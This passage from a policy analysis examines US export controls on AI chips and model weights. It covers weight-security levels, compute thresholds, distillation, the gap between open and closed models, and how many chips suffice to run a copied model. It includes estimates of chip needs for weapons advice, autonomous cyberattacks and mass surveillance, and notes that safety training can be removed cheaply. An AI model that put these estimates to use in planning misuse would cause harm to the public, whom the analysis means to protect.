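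The numbers also apply to different customers. A Polish hospital group buying 3,000 H100s would have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's allowance, but it needs no licence under the Remote Access Rule if it uses the chips itself. Chinese companies could never use the allowance, but under the Diffusion Rule they could have rented any quantity of chips abroad for ordinary work, subject to the EAR's older restrictions, because the rule limited renting only for training covered models. The 12 million threshold is therefore a new restriction for them, while most other buyers face much looser rules in 2026 than in 2025.

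### What remains of the joint design

The Diffusion Rule joined the two controls for four reasons: a rival can copy a model instead of training one, large clusters put valuable weights at risk of theft, the use of American chips can bring foreign weights under US law, and a shortage of chips limits the use of a leaked model.

Unlike the 2025 rule, the 2026 measures do not address the possibility that a developer could copy a model's weights instead of training its own. A Chinese developer still faces restrictions on the chips it would need to train an advanced model, but an American company can generally send it the finished weights without a licence, as it could before 2025. The June letter temporarily covered two models from one developer. Other American developers keep their best weights private for commercial reasons, and this secrecy now provides most of the protection that ECCN 4E091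 was meant to provide.

Export controls on computing clusters also no longer address the theft of model weights. BIS no longer sets storage conditions for weights or limits the share of their chips that American companies can put abroad. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries does not help prevent theft, because it exempts American companies, which own many of the weights worth stealing.

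Part of the legal connection remains. BIS deleted section 734.9(l), the provision on foreign weights, but A&O Shearman and Morrison Foerster report that it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for the chips themselves. If a later administration wanted to control foreign weights again, it would already have jurisdiction over the chips used to train them.

BIS also kept a narrower link between chip and model controls in the provision on customers in the middle. In the earlier example, the data centre falls under the rule because the Japanese developer is supplying a model to a Chinese company. BIS uses its power over chips to discourage the supply of models, much as section 734.9(l) did, but this provision controls the chips and not the weights. It has no effect below 12 million TPP, and it applies more readily to a developer that rents computing power than to one that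 owns its data centre. It also would not stop an American developer from training a model in Virginia and sending the weights to Beijing.

The idea of using chip scarcity as a fallback if a model is copied has survived best. Chinese companies now face limits on renting chips as well as buying them, which makes it harder to run a copied model on a large scale abroad. The January rule weakens this fallback. The H200's fast memory makes it particularly good at running models, and each H200 that BIS approves for China can run a copied model as easily as a Chinese model.

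## Can a licence rule with a compute threshold keep weights from rivals?

ECCN 4E091, the Diffusion Rule's entry for the weights of advanced closed models, could bind developers, cloud companies and their customers, who have businesses to lose if they break the law. It would hardly deter a foreign intelligence service from stealing weights, since copying them from a server in California already involves several crimes.

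The rule could make theft of weights harder only indirectly. Its chip limits would have kept most of the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, which would have helped against theft by local insiders and host governments but not by hackers. Any other protection against theft depended on the security conditions for storing covered weights abroad.

### How well developers guard their weights

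The usual yardstick is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, security companies and AI developers, and defined five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker a developer could expect to withstand:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies
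- SL5: those agencies' top-priority operations

BIS's storage conditions don't match any one RAND security level. They started from FedRAMP High, which covers only unclassified data. The cap on how fast data could leave an interface resembles a measure RAND places at SL3, under which software can use the weights but can't freely read them. The Defense Department construction criteria and the procedures against seizure of chips seem to go further. By comparison, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites US government standards for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, for shielded enclosures and for the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. A facility that met BIS's conditions would probably have been somewhere around SL3, with some features of SL4. It would have been hard for criminals to break into, but a determined state might still have succeeded.

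That could still have been better than the security many developers had at home. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry group working towards SL5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few might have had some SL4 measures and others were much further behind. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Google DeepMind claimed SL2, and guesses that OpenAI was slightly above it. A later estimate, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. These are informal estimates and company claims, not audits, but they all indicate that the companies were not ready for a serious attempt by a major state to steal their weights.

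METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds voluntary commitments on weight security across the policies of twelve companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. The list includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but it includes state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic left protection against state-level theft to a higher standard that it expected to need later.

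BIS did not impose its storage conditions on weights kept in the United States. A developer might therefore have needed better security for a copy in London than for the original in San Francisco, which would have given thieves a reason to target the original. The conditions could still have improved security in the United States if developers had upgraded all their sites together. Thiergart suggests rewarding better security with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations, and permission to store weights abroad would have been a similar reward. But it gave developers no reason to improve security if they were content to serve customers worldwide from American data centres.

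BIS could not simply have required SL5 everywhere, because a strict requirement might have come close to a ban on using covered models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) counts protecting weights against the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security. Thiergart expects it to take cooperation between companies and government, possibly with systems cut off from outside networks, and leaves open whether a developer could keep serving customers at that level.

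The known leaks are more favourable to a licence rule. In 2024 RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. In the first, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and someone posted them online. The second began with an employee of a customer with early access to a model from the French company Mistral. Both leaks started with someone who had received a copy legitimately, and licensing reduces the number of such people. But both models were far below the 10^26 threshold, so 4E091 would not have covered them. A successful intelligence operation may also never come to light, so a count of known leaks could miss it.

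Rivals can also steal the methods for making a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack this knowledge, which exists in code, documents and people's heads. Someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. 4E091 did not cover training methods, although the storage conditions required developers to protect them. A rival that obtained them would still need chips to train a model, so chip controls protect better against this kind of loss than weight controls do.

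### How many models crossed the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations by April 2025, and about 30 with more than 10^25. They forecast that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81.

The forecast assumes that the total computing power used for AI grows about fourfold a year. It divides that computing power between training and other uses, then divides the training share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Growth at a constant rate from two models to 81 would give about ten by late 2026. This figure is only an interpolation, and the true number is uncertain because leading developers rarely publish their training compute.

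The forecast includes models with published weights, which would not have needed a licence. Kumar and Manning expect that American law will not reach models that companies train and release only abroad. That underestimates the reach of the Diffusion Rule, which claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign developers produced with chips subject to American export controls.

The forecast shows that a fixed threshold would cover more models as computing power grows. In early 2025 it covered a couple of the largest models in the world, but by 2028 it would cover dozens, some of them several years old. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep BIS's workload steady, but it would free an older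 model from control merely because someone had trained a bigger one. BIS's own provision for raising the threshold was more sensible in principle, because it depended on which models people could already download.

### Why training compute is an imperfect measure

DeepSeek's R1, the reasoning model that came out a week after BIS announced the rule, shows how much depends on method. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. By the company's account, it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

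6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3% of the threshold of 10^26 operations. R1 needed further training, but that would have had to take nearly thirty times as many operations as V3's training to bring the total to the threshold.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that BIS confused a model's size with its danger. It cites the Ukrainian military's use of models with only millions of weights, running on small computers, and a Chinese-made dataset for training software to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither needs anything close to 10^26 operations. These examples refute the idea that compute measures military danger in general. They are weaker evidence against 4E091, which BIS designed for general-purpose models that could help non-experts build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. R1 is a better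 example because it was a strong general-purpose model.

Another problem is that developers can improve a model after pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of text. When Caputo wrote *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), several companies had reportedly found the returns from larger pretraining runs disappointing, and they were turning to models that work through a problem at length before answering. He expected this shift to weaken rules based on pretraining scale, though he noted that researchers disagreed about whether pretraining had reached a limit.

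The Diffusion Rule partly guarded against this by counting fine-tuning and other later training. A developer that spent 5 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 6 × 10^25 on teaching the model to reason would have exceeded the threshold. But the rule did not count the computing power a model uses to answer questions, and two models with the same training compute can differ considerably in what they achieve if one makes better use of extra time to work on a problem.

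Removing a model's safeguards takes almost no compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. The Diffusion Rule's allowance for retraining published models could not plausibly have been small enough to exclude this kind of change.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look, not measure how dangerous they are. A developer can calculate training compute in advance, but has to test the model to find out what it can do. According to Caputo, as long as scale drives progress, regulators can also follow the chips and electricity, predict roughly how capable the next model will be, and concentrate on a few large companies instead of burdening everyone else.

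This is a good defence of thresholds, but it fits the European Union's AI Act better than the Diffusion Rule. Under the Act, training with more than 10^25 operations creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds. Under 4E091, exceeding the compute threshold triggered the licence requirement without any test for dangerous abilities. BIS would have reviewed each application, but with a presumption of denial for recipients based outside the first tier.

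BIS also could not examine models that its compute threshold had missed. It could have lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, but that would have covered many more ordinary models. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that level by the end of 2028. Gupta and Reddie would instead base controls on regularly updated tests of abilities relevant to weapons. Such tests would more closely match what BIS was worried about, but developers would learn whether they needed a licence only after training the model, and the government would have to keep the tests current.

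### Training on another model's answers

A rival that can't get a closed model's weights can try distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers to many questions. The imitation is usually weaker than the original, and the rival still needs chips to train and run it. But the rival never handles the original weights, so 4E091 would not have required a licence.

Training a model on another model's outputs can take a small amount of text. DeepSeek made six smaller reasoning models by training existing open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. If each example had 5,000 tokens, the total would be 4 billion tokens, or around 16 gigabytes of text. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a customer would pay $40,000.

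The rule's storage conditions would not have stopped distillation either. For an 800-gigabyte model, the special precautions for interfaces began at about 51 kilobytes per second, but a distiller could collect 16 gigabytes in six months at about one kilobyte per second. Queries spread across several accounts would look like ordinary use.

BIS's rules for counting training operations could bring such an imitation under 4E091, but this classification mattered only when someone wanted to export it. A Chinese developer that used its imitation at home exported nothing, and one that published the weights could use the exemption for open models. American companies could refuse Chinese customers, but Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a well-funded competitor may be able to buy access through an intermediary.

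It is hard to know how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. The Decoder suggests that it may explain the uneven results of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, which would make sense if it had learned from American models that refused to write such exploits. This explanation is a hypothesis, because testing a finished model does not show where its training data came from.

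### The gap between open and closed models

BIS's exemption for published weights mattered less while the best models were closed. RAND points out that protecting particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it.

DeepSeek released R1 under a permissive licence and anyone could download it, which made the exemption look more important than it had a week earlier. Gomes reasonably sees the release as evidence that restricting hardware and access cannot by itself stop highly capable models from emerging and spreading, but it did not put open models permanently level with closed ones. In November 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the most capable Chinese model at the time. It still lagged behind the leading American models and was only a modest improvement on a DeepSeek model CAISI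 had tested earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how many months open-weight models trail the frontier, using 70 short cybersecurity tasks and longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

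AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it used only a few. It also warns that the result applies only to cybersecurity and does not predict how quickly open models will match the large advances seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

K3 was an early test. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) evaluated it jointly and found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. On 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never made the target run an attacker's own code, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

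On the simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, but the agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone had given it initial access.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that the gap is real but narrowing. They caution that the agencies tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance, and that K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark.

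A closed model's lead in cybersecurity may therefore last only a few months, although K3's failure on the hardest tasks suggests that a large advance can widen the lead again. A weight control is most valuable before a rival can download a comparable model.

### Would Kimi K3 have raised the threshold?

A strong open model would have raised the Diffusion Rule's threshold only if matching that model with the most efficient published methods took more than 10^26 operations.

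K3 was among the leading open-weight models of 2026, but its training compute is unknown. It has 2.8 trillion weights in total. Estimating the compute also requires the number of weights used for each token and the number of training tokens.

Its predecessor allows a rough guess. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2, released in 2025, uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. If K3 uses the same proportion, it has about 90 billion weights at work on each token. To reach 10^26 operations, Moonshot would have had to train it on:

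10^26 ÷ (6 × 90 billion) ≈ 185 trillion tokens

Caputo cites an estimate that the world's stock of suitable text is about 300 trillion tokens, and says that leading models used around 15 trillion when he wrote. Training K3 on 40 trillion tokens would have taken about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly a fifth of the threshold. The total could have been several times higher if Moonshot used a different design or a lot of later training. Still, K3 probably would not have changed the threshold.

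There are two legal complications. First, if Moonshot trained K3 on a closed American model's answers, and if BIS applied its usual counting rules to M, the operations used to train the American model might also have counted. M could then have passed 10^26, and a Chinese developer's imitation of an American model would have helped to free other American models from control. Second, Moonshot released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. Under the EAR, information counts as published only if people may pass it on without restriction, so depending on the licence's terms, lawyers could have disputed whether the exemption applied.

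If the threshold had stayed at 10^26 operations, an American company would probably still have needed a licence to send the weights of Grok 3 to a customer in Brazil, even though that customer could have downloaded K3, which is almost certainly more capable. The more serious problem is that the rule could have failed to cover capable models. If K3 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, an equally capable closed American model trained in the same way would also have fallen below the threshold, even though K3 can carry out a simple network attack unaided.

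### The transfers a licence would have stopped

The control would have been most effective against open, deliberate transfers. An American developer would have needed a licence from BIS to sell the weights of a covered model to a Chinese company, install a copy in an Indian bank's own data centre, or leave one with a cheap hosting company in a second-tier country. Large American companies would probably have complied because their lawyers would have insisted.

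Foreign developers would have been harder to police, because weights do not pass through customs. If a French company had sold a covered model to China, BIS might have learned of it only from an informant, an audit or a product that behaved so much like the French model that it raised suspicion.

Commey offers a way to judge how much it helps to block one of a rival's routes to a comparable model. The rival could develop its own, steal one, distil one, buy access or download a foreign release. If the routes are independent and each succeeds at a constant yearly rate, the expected wait in years is one divided by the sum of the rates. Commey's illustrative total of 0.95 per year for a sophisticated adversary gives a wait of about 1.05 years.

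Suppose buying the weights contributes 0.05 to the total annual rate of 0.95. Blocking sales would reduce the rate to 0.90 and lengthen the expected wait from 1.05 to 1.11 years, a gain of about three weeks. If sales contributed 0.5 of the same total, blocking them would add 14 months. These contributions are hypothetical, and the routes may not be independent, since a rival that can't buy a model may try harder to steal one. But the result depends mainly on how often developers would have sold their weights to rivals. The leading American developers of closed models kept their weights private even when they generally needed no licence to sell them, so the smaller gain seems more realistic for China.

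Companies in friendly countries have fewer alternatives. A Polish bank is unlikely to steal a model, and it may have a good reason to want its own copy. Commey reports that after the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's code, so the company's security team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A bank that needed a covered closed model for similar work would have faced a presumption of denial, while a capable state adversary could still have tried the other routes.

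Most of the transfers BIS could have stopped would therefore have been to customers who were not rivals. Stopping them would still have had some security value, because every additional holder is another place a model can leak from, as Meta found with LLaMA. BIS would have gained that protection mainly by refusing copies to banks, governments and cloud companies in India, Poland and other second-tier countries.

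## How far does a shortage of chips limit the use of a copied model?

If a rival gets hold of a model's weights, the chip controls remain as a fallback. Each chip can produce only so many tokens per second, however many copies of the model its owner has:

total output = number of chips × output per chip

A shortage of chips therefore limits the number of answers a copied model can give but not their quality. Models that reason at length before answering are a partial exception. Caputo notes that they seem to get better results when they use more computing power on each question, which favours whoever has the most chips. A rival with few chips would have to choose between many quick answers and a smaller number of good ones.

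### From chips to answers

In early 2025 DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures about the service that ran its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links between chips. An eight-chip server generated an average of 14,800 tokens per second, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*.

That rate applies only to servers that were writing answers. Other servers read the users' inputs at 73,700 tokens per second each, counting text that DeepSeek had already processed and stored. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports 608 billion tokens of input and 168 billion of output over 24 hours. At these rates, DeepSeek needed about 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing, or roughly 1,800 chips in total. Averaged across all these servers, output was about 8,600 tokens per second per server, or 1,070 per chip.

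Measurements by developers of software for running models suggest that DeepSeek's figures are realistic. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second for each server of eight H100s, with inputs of 2,000 tokens. vLLM reports 2,200 per second for each H200, or 17,600 for a server of eight.

DeepSeek's users received between 20 and 22 tokens per second, several times faster than most people read. The table uses 21 tokens per second and covers three quantities of H100s: 750, the number at which the Remote Access Rule begins to require a licence; 1,700, the number the Diffusion Rule let a corporate group import each year without a licence; and 50,000, a second-tier country's allocation.

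| H100s | Output per second | Output per day | Answers in progress at once | Same, if every server only wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 800,000 tokens | 69 billion tokens | 38,000 | 66,000 |
| 1,700 | 1.8 million | 157 billion | 87,000 | 150,000 |
| 50,000 | 54 million | 4.6 trillion | 2.5 million | 4.4 million |

The service could have many more users than answers in progress, because people use a chatbot for only part of the day. If each user received 5,000 tokens a day, or about 3,750 words, 750 H100s could serve almost 14 million people with perfectly even demand. A real service needs spare chips for busy hours, so half as many people would be more realistic.

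### Larger models, longer inputs and smaller installations

These results depend heavily on the size of the model. The leading American developers don't publish the sizes of their closed models. If a copied model used ten times V3's 37 billion weights per token, the chips would have to do about ten times as much arithmetic, and the 750 H100s could generate about 3,800 answers at once. Compressing the weights would recover some of the lost capacity.

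The length of the input can matter as much as the size of the model. A chatbot might read a few paragraphs before answering, but an AI agent that writes software may have to work with a large body of code at once. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) reports an average input of about 98,000 tokens in two hours of data from DeepSeek's service for its newer V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97% of this text, which saves most of the arithmetic. But the chips still have to hold data on every token of the conversation in memory while the model writes.

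V3 stores about 70 kilobytes of data per token, so a conversation of 98,000 tokens takes up almost 7 gigabytes. If half of an H100's 80 gigabytes is free to store conversations, one chip can hold five or six of this length, and 750 chips can hold about 4,400, roughly a ninth of the number in the table. The reduction would be smaller for a model that stored less data per token.

Small installations are also much less efficient. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that different requests activate different parts of a model like V3. The chips have to load all of those parts from memory, and they need many simultaneous requests to make good use of each load. In the benchmark *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), a single server running DeepSeek-V3.1 generated at most 865 tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests and only 38 with one. The higher figure is about 6% of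 what DeepSeek got from each server generating text in its large installation. Part of the difference is due to the H20 being much slower at arithmetic than DeepSeek's H800s.

The type of chip also matters because TPP leaves out memory speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the H20's arithmetic performance at about 15% of the H200's, but says its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 for running models. A cap in TPP can therefore be much looser for running models than for training them. Newer chips such as the B200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which doubles their speed compared with 8-bit numbers but leaves their TPP unchanged.

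OpenAI's service gives a rough idea of how optimistic the table is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s and around a billion users at the end of 2025. It also estimates that OpenAI split its computing that year about evenly between research and inference, which suggests that the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s served users. At DeepSeek's rates, 54,000 would have been enough to provide 5,000 tokens per person per day. The sixteenfold difference presumably reflects larger models, longer answers, images, business customers and spare capacity.

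A cluster too small to train a leading model can still run one for a great many people. At OpenAI's ratio, 750 H100s would serve about 900,000 people, 1,700 would serve 2 million, and 50,000 would serve 59 million. By this measure, the Diffusion Rule's allowances were not tight for most buyers. In a year, one company could import nearly enough chips without a licence to run DeepSeek's whole service for V3 and R1. At OpenAI's ratio, Poland's allocation could have served everyone in Poland, while India's could have served only about 4% of Indians, though companies with validated status could have added more chips.

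### The chips China can already use

The caps in the table did not apply to China. What matters there is how much computing power Chinese organisations have obtained anyway. ChinaTalk counts it in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total speed at 8-bit arithmetic:

| How China obtained the computing power | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
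| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million |
| Chinese-made or Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Renting abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk's count of chips sold comes to 2.8 million, which is 56 times a second-tier country's allocation. It makes no deduction for chips that have since burned out. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two writers did not compare results until they had finished, but the second admits to a lot of guesswork and says that both estimates could be wrong.

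The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a higher estimate in October 2026. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, gives the current figure as 4.6 million H100 equivalents and IFP's forecast for 2027 as 8.8 million, about 65% of it from American-designed chips. A higher figure than ChinaTalk's is to be expected because IFP's is more recent and Chinese companies kept acquiring chips during 2026.

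Counting chips in H100 equivalents probably understates what China could do with a copied model. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100s because it compares chips by arithmetic speed. If an H20 is as good as an H100 for running a model (inference), ChinaTalk's total rises from 2.8 million H100 equivalents to about 4.1 million.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated in a working paper that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true number could have been between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Based on that range, smuggled chips made up between 1% and 30% of the inference computing power that China acquired that year.

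Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were diverted to China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing from legitimate supply chains, adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each was likely to sell.

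The allegations alone cover almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Half of those come from a case in which US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Courts have not tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling nobody has noticed. Epoch's central assumption, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators have found about a quarter of all smuggling.

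Trade statistics provide separate evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 130,000 H100s at $25,000 each. Some of the servers may not have held AI chips, but the gap is large enough to make a very low estimate of smuggling hard to believe.

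**Domestic production.** Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Its best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of an H100, so the year's output equals roughly 750,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power.

Huawei is limited mainly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory. If it could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch AI. Other Chinese companies also make chips. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Tom's Hardware), citing the *Financial Times*, puts China's total supply for 2026 at up to 3.5 million chips of all types, against demand of well over 5 million. Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year, which are mostly useful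 for simpler work such as reading inputs.

Chinese chips are most ready for running models. Freedom Bunker reports that DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash for its customers on Huawei's Ascend 950. DeepSeek is also training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, but nobody yet knows how well that will work.

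China's rented computing power is the hardest to estimate, because cloud companies don't publish how much they sell to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk and IFP both put it at about a million H100 equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a range, from 670,000 to 9 million. IFP forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but it did so before the Remote Access Rule.

The rule has already changed companies' plans. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that the three companies are moving part of their 2027 spending to Chinese suppliers, which can't keep up with demand. Nvidia has also stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, they would have about 1.8 million H100 equivalents left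 by ChinaTalk's figures, or 3.6 million by IFP's.

Running stolen weights on rented chips would be risky, because the thief would have to upload the weights to another company's data centre, possibly an American-owned one, where staff or investigators might find them. A company that had bought the weights legally, or downloaded an open model, would not have this problem.

Smuggled and rented chips together account for just over half of ChinaTalk's total. Many of them passed through second-tier countries or are still there, and the Diffusion Rule would have capped how many chips those countries could import. The caps might therefore have reduced China's computing power considerably, even though they were loose for most of the countries they covered. They would not have removed chips already in China.

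### Harmful uses that need only a few servers

A national shortage makes little difference to someone who needs a small amount of output. Suppose that a terrorist group has V3's weights, one H20 server and a hundred questions about a weapon. If each answer takes 1,000 tokens, the server can write them all, one after another, in about 45 minutes. (V3 may not know enough to be much help, but a more capable model of the same size would be no slower.)

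Cyberattacks take more work but not necessarily many chips. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of its ten attempts at the simulated network attack. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of three servers with eight H100s each. An attacker with three or four such servers could keep trying until one attempt succeeded, at least against a network as poorly defended as the one in the test.

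Small quantities of chips are also easy to get. CNAS cites a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. At DeepSeek's rates, those chips could generate about 120,000 answers at once. According to Epoch, the buyer was a Chinese electrical appliance company, and the order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation. A Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist, according to procurement records cited in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*.

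Mass surveillance of text needs relatively few chips because a model reads much faster than it writes. Suppose a government wants to scan a billion 50-token messages a day and have the model write five tokens about each. DeepSeek's reading servers each processed about 32,000 tokens per second, excluding text already stored. The government would need around 18 servers for reading and four for writing, or fewer than 200 chips. But a much smaller model could probably do this work, so a copied model from a leading developer might not add much.

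A rival could also use the copy's output to train smaller models of its own. DeepSeek's six smaller reasoning models needed roughly 4 billion tokens of training data. The rival could generate that many in about an hour and a half with 750 H100s, or in less than two months with the single H20 server. The smaller models would need less computing power to run, which would further reduce the effect of the shortage.

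BIS was therefore right to treat leaked weights as a danger that chip controls could not contain. The controls could prevent these uses only if they kept the stock of chips below what many universities own.

### Use across an economy or an army

Supporters of chip limits can reply that national power depends on using AI at scale, and that a shortage of chips would limit such use. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to users, a service for all 1.4 billion people in China would need about 1.2 million H100s. That is two thirds of the Chinese supply implied by ChinaTalk's figures, excluding rented chips. Chinese companies already use those chips to train models and run existing products, so they could offer such a service only by giving up a lot of that work.

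Agents would use up the stock faster. If all 1.8 million H100 equivalents had as much memory as H100s and ran a model like V3 with inputs of 98,000 tokens, they could support about 10 million agents at once. China has more than 700 million workers, so there would be about one agent for every 70 workers. A larger model would probably mean fewer agents.

For economic competition, China's number of chips relative to the United States matters more than the absolute number. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, American cloud companies account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022. If American and Chinese companies had the same model and China could no longer rent chips, the Americans could run it at almost nine times the scale. IFP estimated earlier that, without chip exports or smuggling, the American advantage in chips produced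 in 2026 would be 21 to 49 times. IFP also argued that selling American chips to China would add to Chinese computing power rather than replace domestic production, because Huawei can't meet demand.

Those ratios depend on continued enforcement and don't measure how well each country uses its capacity. Chinese companies might get more out of each chip because they have had to. But a ninefold difference is hard to overcome with better software, especially when American companies can copy published improvements.

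Military use is harder to classify. To run 200,000 agents around the clock, one for every ten people on active duty, the Chinese armed forces would need about 35,000 H100s, assuming a model like V3 and long inputs. That is less than 2% of the stock, excluding rented chips, and the government could order companies to hand them over. The shortage would make this expensive for the companies but would probably not stop the armed forces. It might limit them if they wanted millions of agents or used very large models that take a long time to answer.

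Chip limits also increase the incentive to steal a model, because a shortage hurts training more than it hurts the use of a finished model. The Straits Times reports that after the Remote Access Rule came out, the Chinese developer Z.ai fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot warned that its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects the limits on renting to mainly affect the large pretraining runs behind such releases. A company that can't train its next model has more reason to want a copy of someone else's, and China already has enough chips to run one for tens of millions of people.

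A shortage of chips therefore mainly limits commercial services, the use of agents throughout an economy, and companies that want to run a copied model while training their own. It slows large military programmes only if the government won't take chips from civilian users. Export controls make little difference to weapons advice, most cyberattacks and the training of imitations, because a rival needs so few chips for them.
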